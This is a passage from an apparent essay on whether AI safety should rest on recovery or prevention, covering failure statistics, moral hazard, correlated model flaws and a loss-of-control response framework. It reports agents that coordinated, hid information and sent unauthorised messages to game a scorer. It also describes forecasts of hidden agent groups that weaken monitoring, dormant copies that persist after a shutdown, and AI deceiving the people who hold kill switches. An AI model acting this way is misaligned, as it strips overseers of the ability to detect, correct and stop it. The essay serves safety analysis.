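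If B's operators learn enough from their failures to halve the failure rate, B's annual loss becomes 10 + 190q, and the threshold moves to a share of about 44%, below which B does better.

Past failures can help estimate what share of failures are irreversible. An operator that has recovered from 100 failures in a row can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3%, provided that future failures resemble past ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption. The record is also biased for failures that would end civilisation, because nobody would be left to record them.

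The comparison also treats an irreversible failure as a loss of 100 units, after which the operator carries on. That is reasonable for a leaked file, but if an irreversible failure ends everything, the average annual loss is the wrong measure. Suppose only 1% of failures are irreversible. Over ten years, A fails ten times and has about a 10% chance of at least one irreversible failure, while B fails 40 times and has about a 33% chance. B's average annual loss is much lower, but it is more than three times as likely to have an irreversible failure. Preferring recovery is therefore justified only if there is a limit on how bad an irreversible failure can be, as well as evidence that such failures are uncommon.

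### Riskier releases

Good recovery may also encourage companies to take more risks. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance are less careful. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of a failure that costs the public $100 million, for an expected cost of $2 million. Better rollback and faster warnings cut the damage to $50 million. If the company responds by releasing a model with a 5% chance of failure, the expected cost rises to $2.5 million, and the public is worse off than before recovery improved.

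AI companies have reasons to behave this way. Kolt (2024) notes that the leading developers are under great pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. Short similarly criticized Wildavsky for assuming that companies' short-term interests fit the kind of trial and error that improves safety. Short thought investigation had rarely supported that assumption. The errors also often harm people who don't benefit from the trials.

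Defenders of recovery can reply that prevention has the same problem, because a company may become careless after its model passes a test. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a company will sometimes withhold a model even though it could roll it back after release. But this is a single case, and incentives like those Kolt describes apply to every release.

A better reply is to make companies pay for the harm and to set release limits that don't loosen when recovery improves. Wildavsky, however, thought American courts had made it too easy to hold companies liable without proving fault. Katzman found this surprising in an advocate of resilience, because compensation spreads the cost of accidents and can make new technology more acceptable to the people it might hurt.

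### One flaw in every copy

Recovery depends on something that still works after the failure. Suppose a hospital's AI system fails on 1% of days and its fallback, a different model, also fails on 1%. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same day about once every 27 years. If a tenth of each model's failures come from a flaw they share, both will fail on the same day about once every two and a half years.

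Popular AI models make this worse, because millions of people may use identical copies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Windows that a single worm could spread through all of them. Wildavsky's own argument for backups depends on the backups failing independently.

Their remedy is to have more developers, models and regulators. This variety helps less if the models share training data or run in the same data centre. Open-weight models add variety, but nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous.

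Unlike Windows computers, AI agents can coordinate, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. A hospital that uses one AI agent to check another therefore relies on the two having different flaws and not cooperating. A person or a simple program can be a more independent check, but is usually slower or cruder.

### What small failures teach about large ones

Learning from small failures helps prevent large ones only if the two are similar. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Staff also learn most from the failures they notice, so a company can become very good at catching careless agents without learning anything about agents careful enough to avoid detection.

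Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it may be the last clear warning before it is too late. Compared with the misbehaviour known six months earlier, when single agents altered tests or looked up answers, the attack felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In late August 2026, she expected that within about six months agents would be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring meant to find it. The agents in the July attack left plenty of evidence because they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not human investigators.

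Some readers of her post disagreed. One suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that sending messages and hiding information had helped them do so. Another doubted that most ways of seizing power would be available within six months, though a third pointed out that her forecast was about hidden agents, not a takeover by that date. Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion quickly, and OpenAI acted quickly once its staff took an alert seriously, which gives some support to a calmer reading.

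The less alarming explanation of the agents' motives is plausible, but it offers limited reassurance. An agent that pursues only a high score will hide from people if hiding raises the score. OpenAI learned a good deal from the attack about unsolvable tasks and unauthorised messages, which supports the claim that developers learn from failures. The attack is much weaker evidence that the next serious failure will be as easy to see. The six months end in late February 2027, and even if no hidden agents have been found by then, that result would be hard to interpret.

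### Degrees of loss of control

In the most extreme failures, people lose control of an AI system altogether. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly or impossible". The July attack does not meet this definition, because OpenAI could still stop the tests.

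Gruetzemacher bases a plan on whether regaining control is costly or impossible. Costly cases, which he divides into accidental and adversarial, need a response plan. Once control is impossible to regain, a response plan is useless, so all preparation has to happen before then.

| Loss of control | Example | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to reverse, accidental | Agents interact too quickly for people to step in | Automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset |
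| Costly to reverse, adversarial | Agents work to stay out of human control | Planned steps, from isolating machines to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power |
| Impossible to reverse | AI systems control whatever people would need to stop them | Changes made beforehand so that people can still stop them |

Adversarial cases are harder because containing the agents isn't enough. Any dormant copies on other machines can start again when the networks come back. Staff have to find and remove these copies before restoring the networks, and that may take much longer than the shutdown.

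The shutdown itself could also do enormous harm. Suppose a country's hospitals can work for two days without computer networks, but removing the copies takes ten. Officials will hesitate to order the shutdown, and the agents will have more time to spread. Officials can give the order much more easily if the hospitals have prepared to work for ten days with paper records and stored medicines. Gruetzemacher therefore counts supplies of food, medicine and power as preparation for losing control of AI.

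For cases that would be impossible to reverse, he wants to change the conditions in advance so that regaining control is possible, though very costly. His examples include hardware that needs cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous system can act, and physical switches that let people shut down energy supplies. These measures prevent people from losing the means to recover, so both sides of the argument have reason to support them. But they depend on the people who control them, whom an AI system might deceive or persuade.

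Gruetzemacher considers this kind of preparation politically easier than slowing AI development. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also favour resilience, give reasons to doubt this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They argue that resilience requires legislators to fund it and many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, they say, because the president can often do it alone.

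Gruetzemacher also leaves detection out of his framework, though he acknowledges that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. A circuit breaker can help in those cases only if something triggers it in time.

Recovery that is difficult now can also become impossible later. Gruetzemacher's accidental cases include people becoming so dependent on AI that they lose essential skills or can no longer agree to switch it off. A circuit breaker would do little for a hospital whose staff had forgotten how to work without the system. Sienicki and Sienicki would call such a loss permanent only once people had no realistic way to restore their influence. A hospital could check how close it was to that point by switching the system off for one planned day a year, with extra staff on duty, and recording what staff could no longer do.
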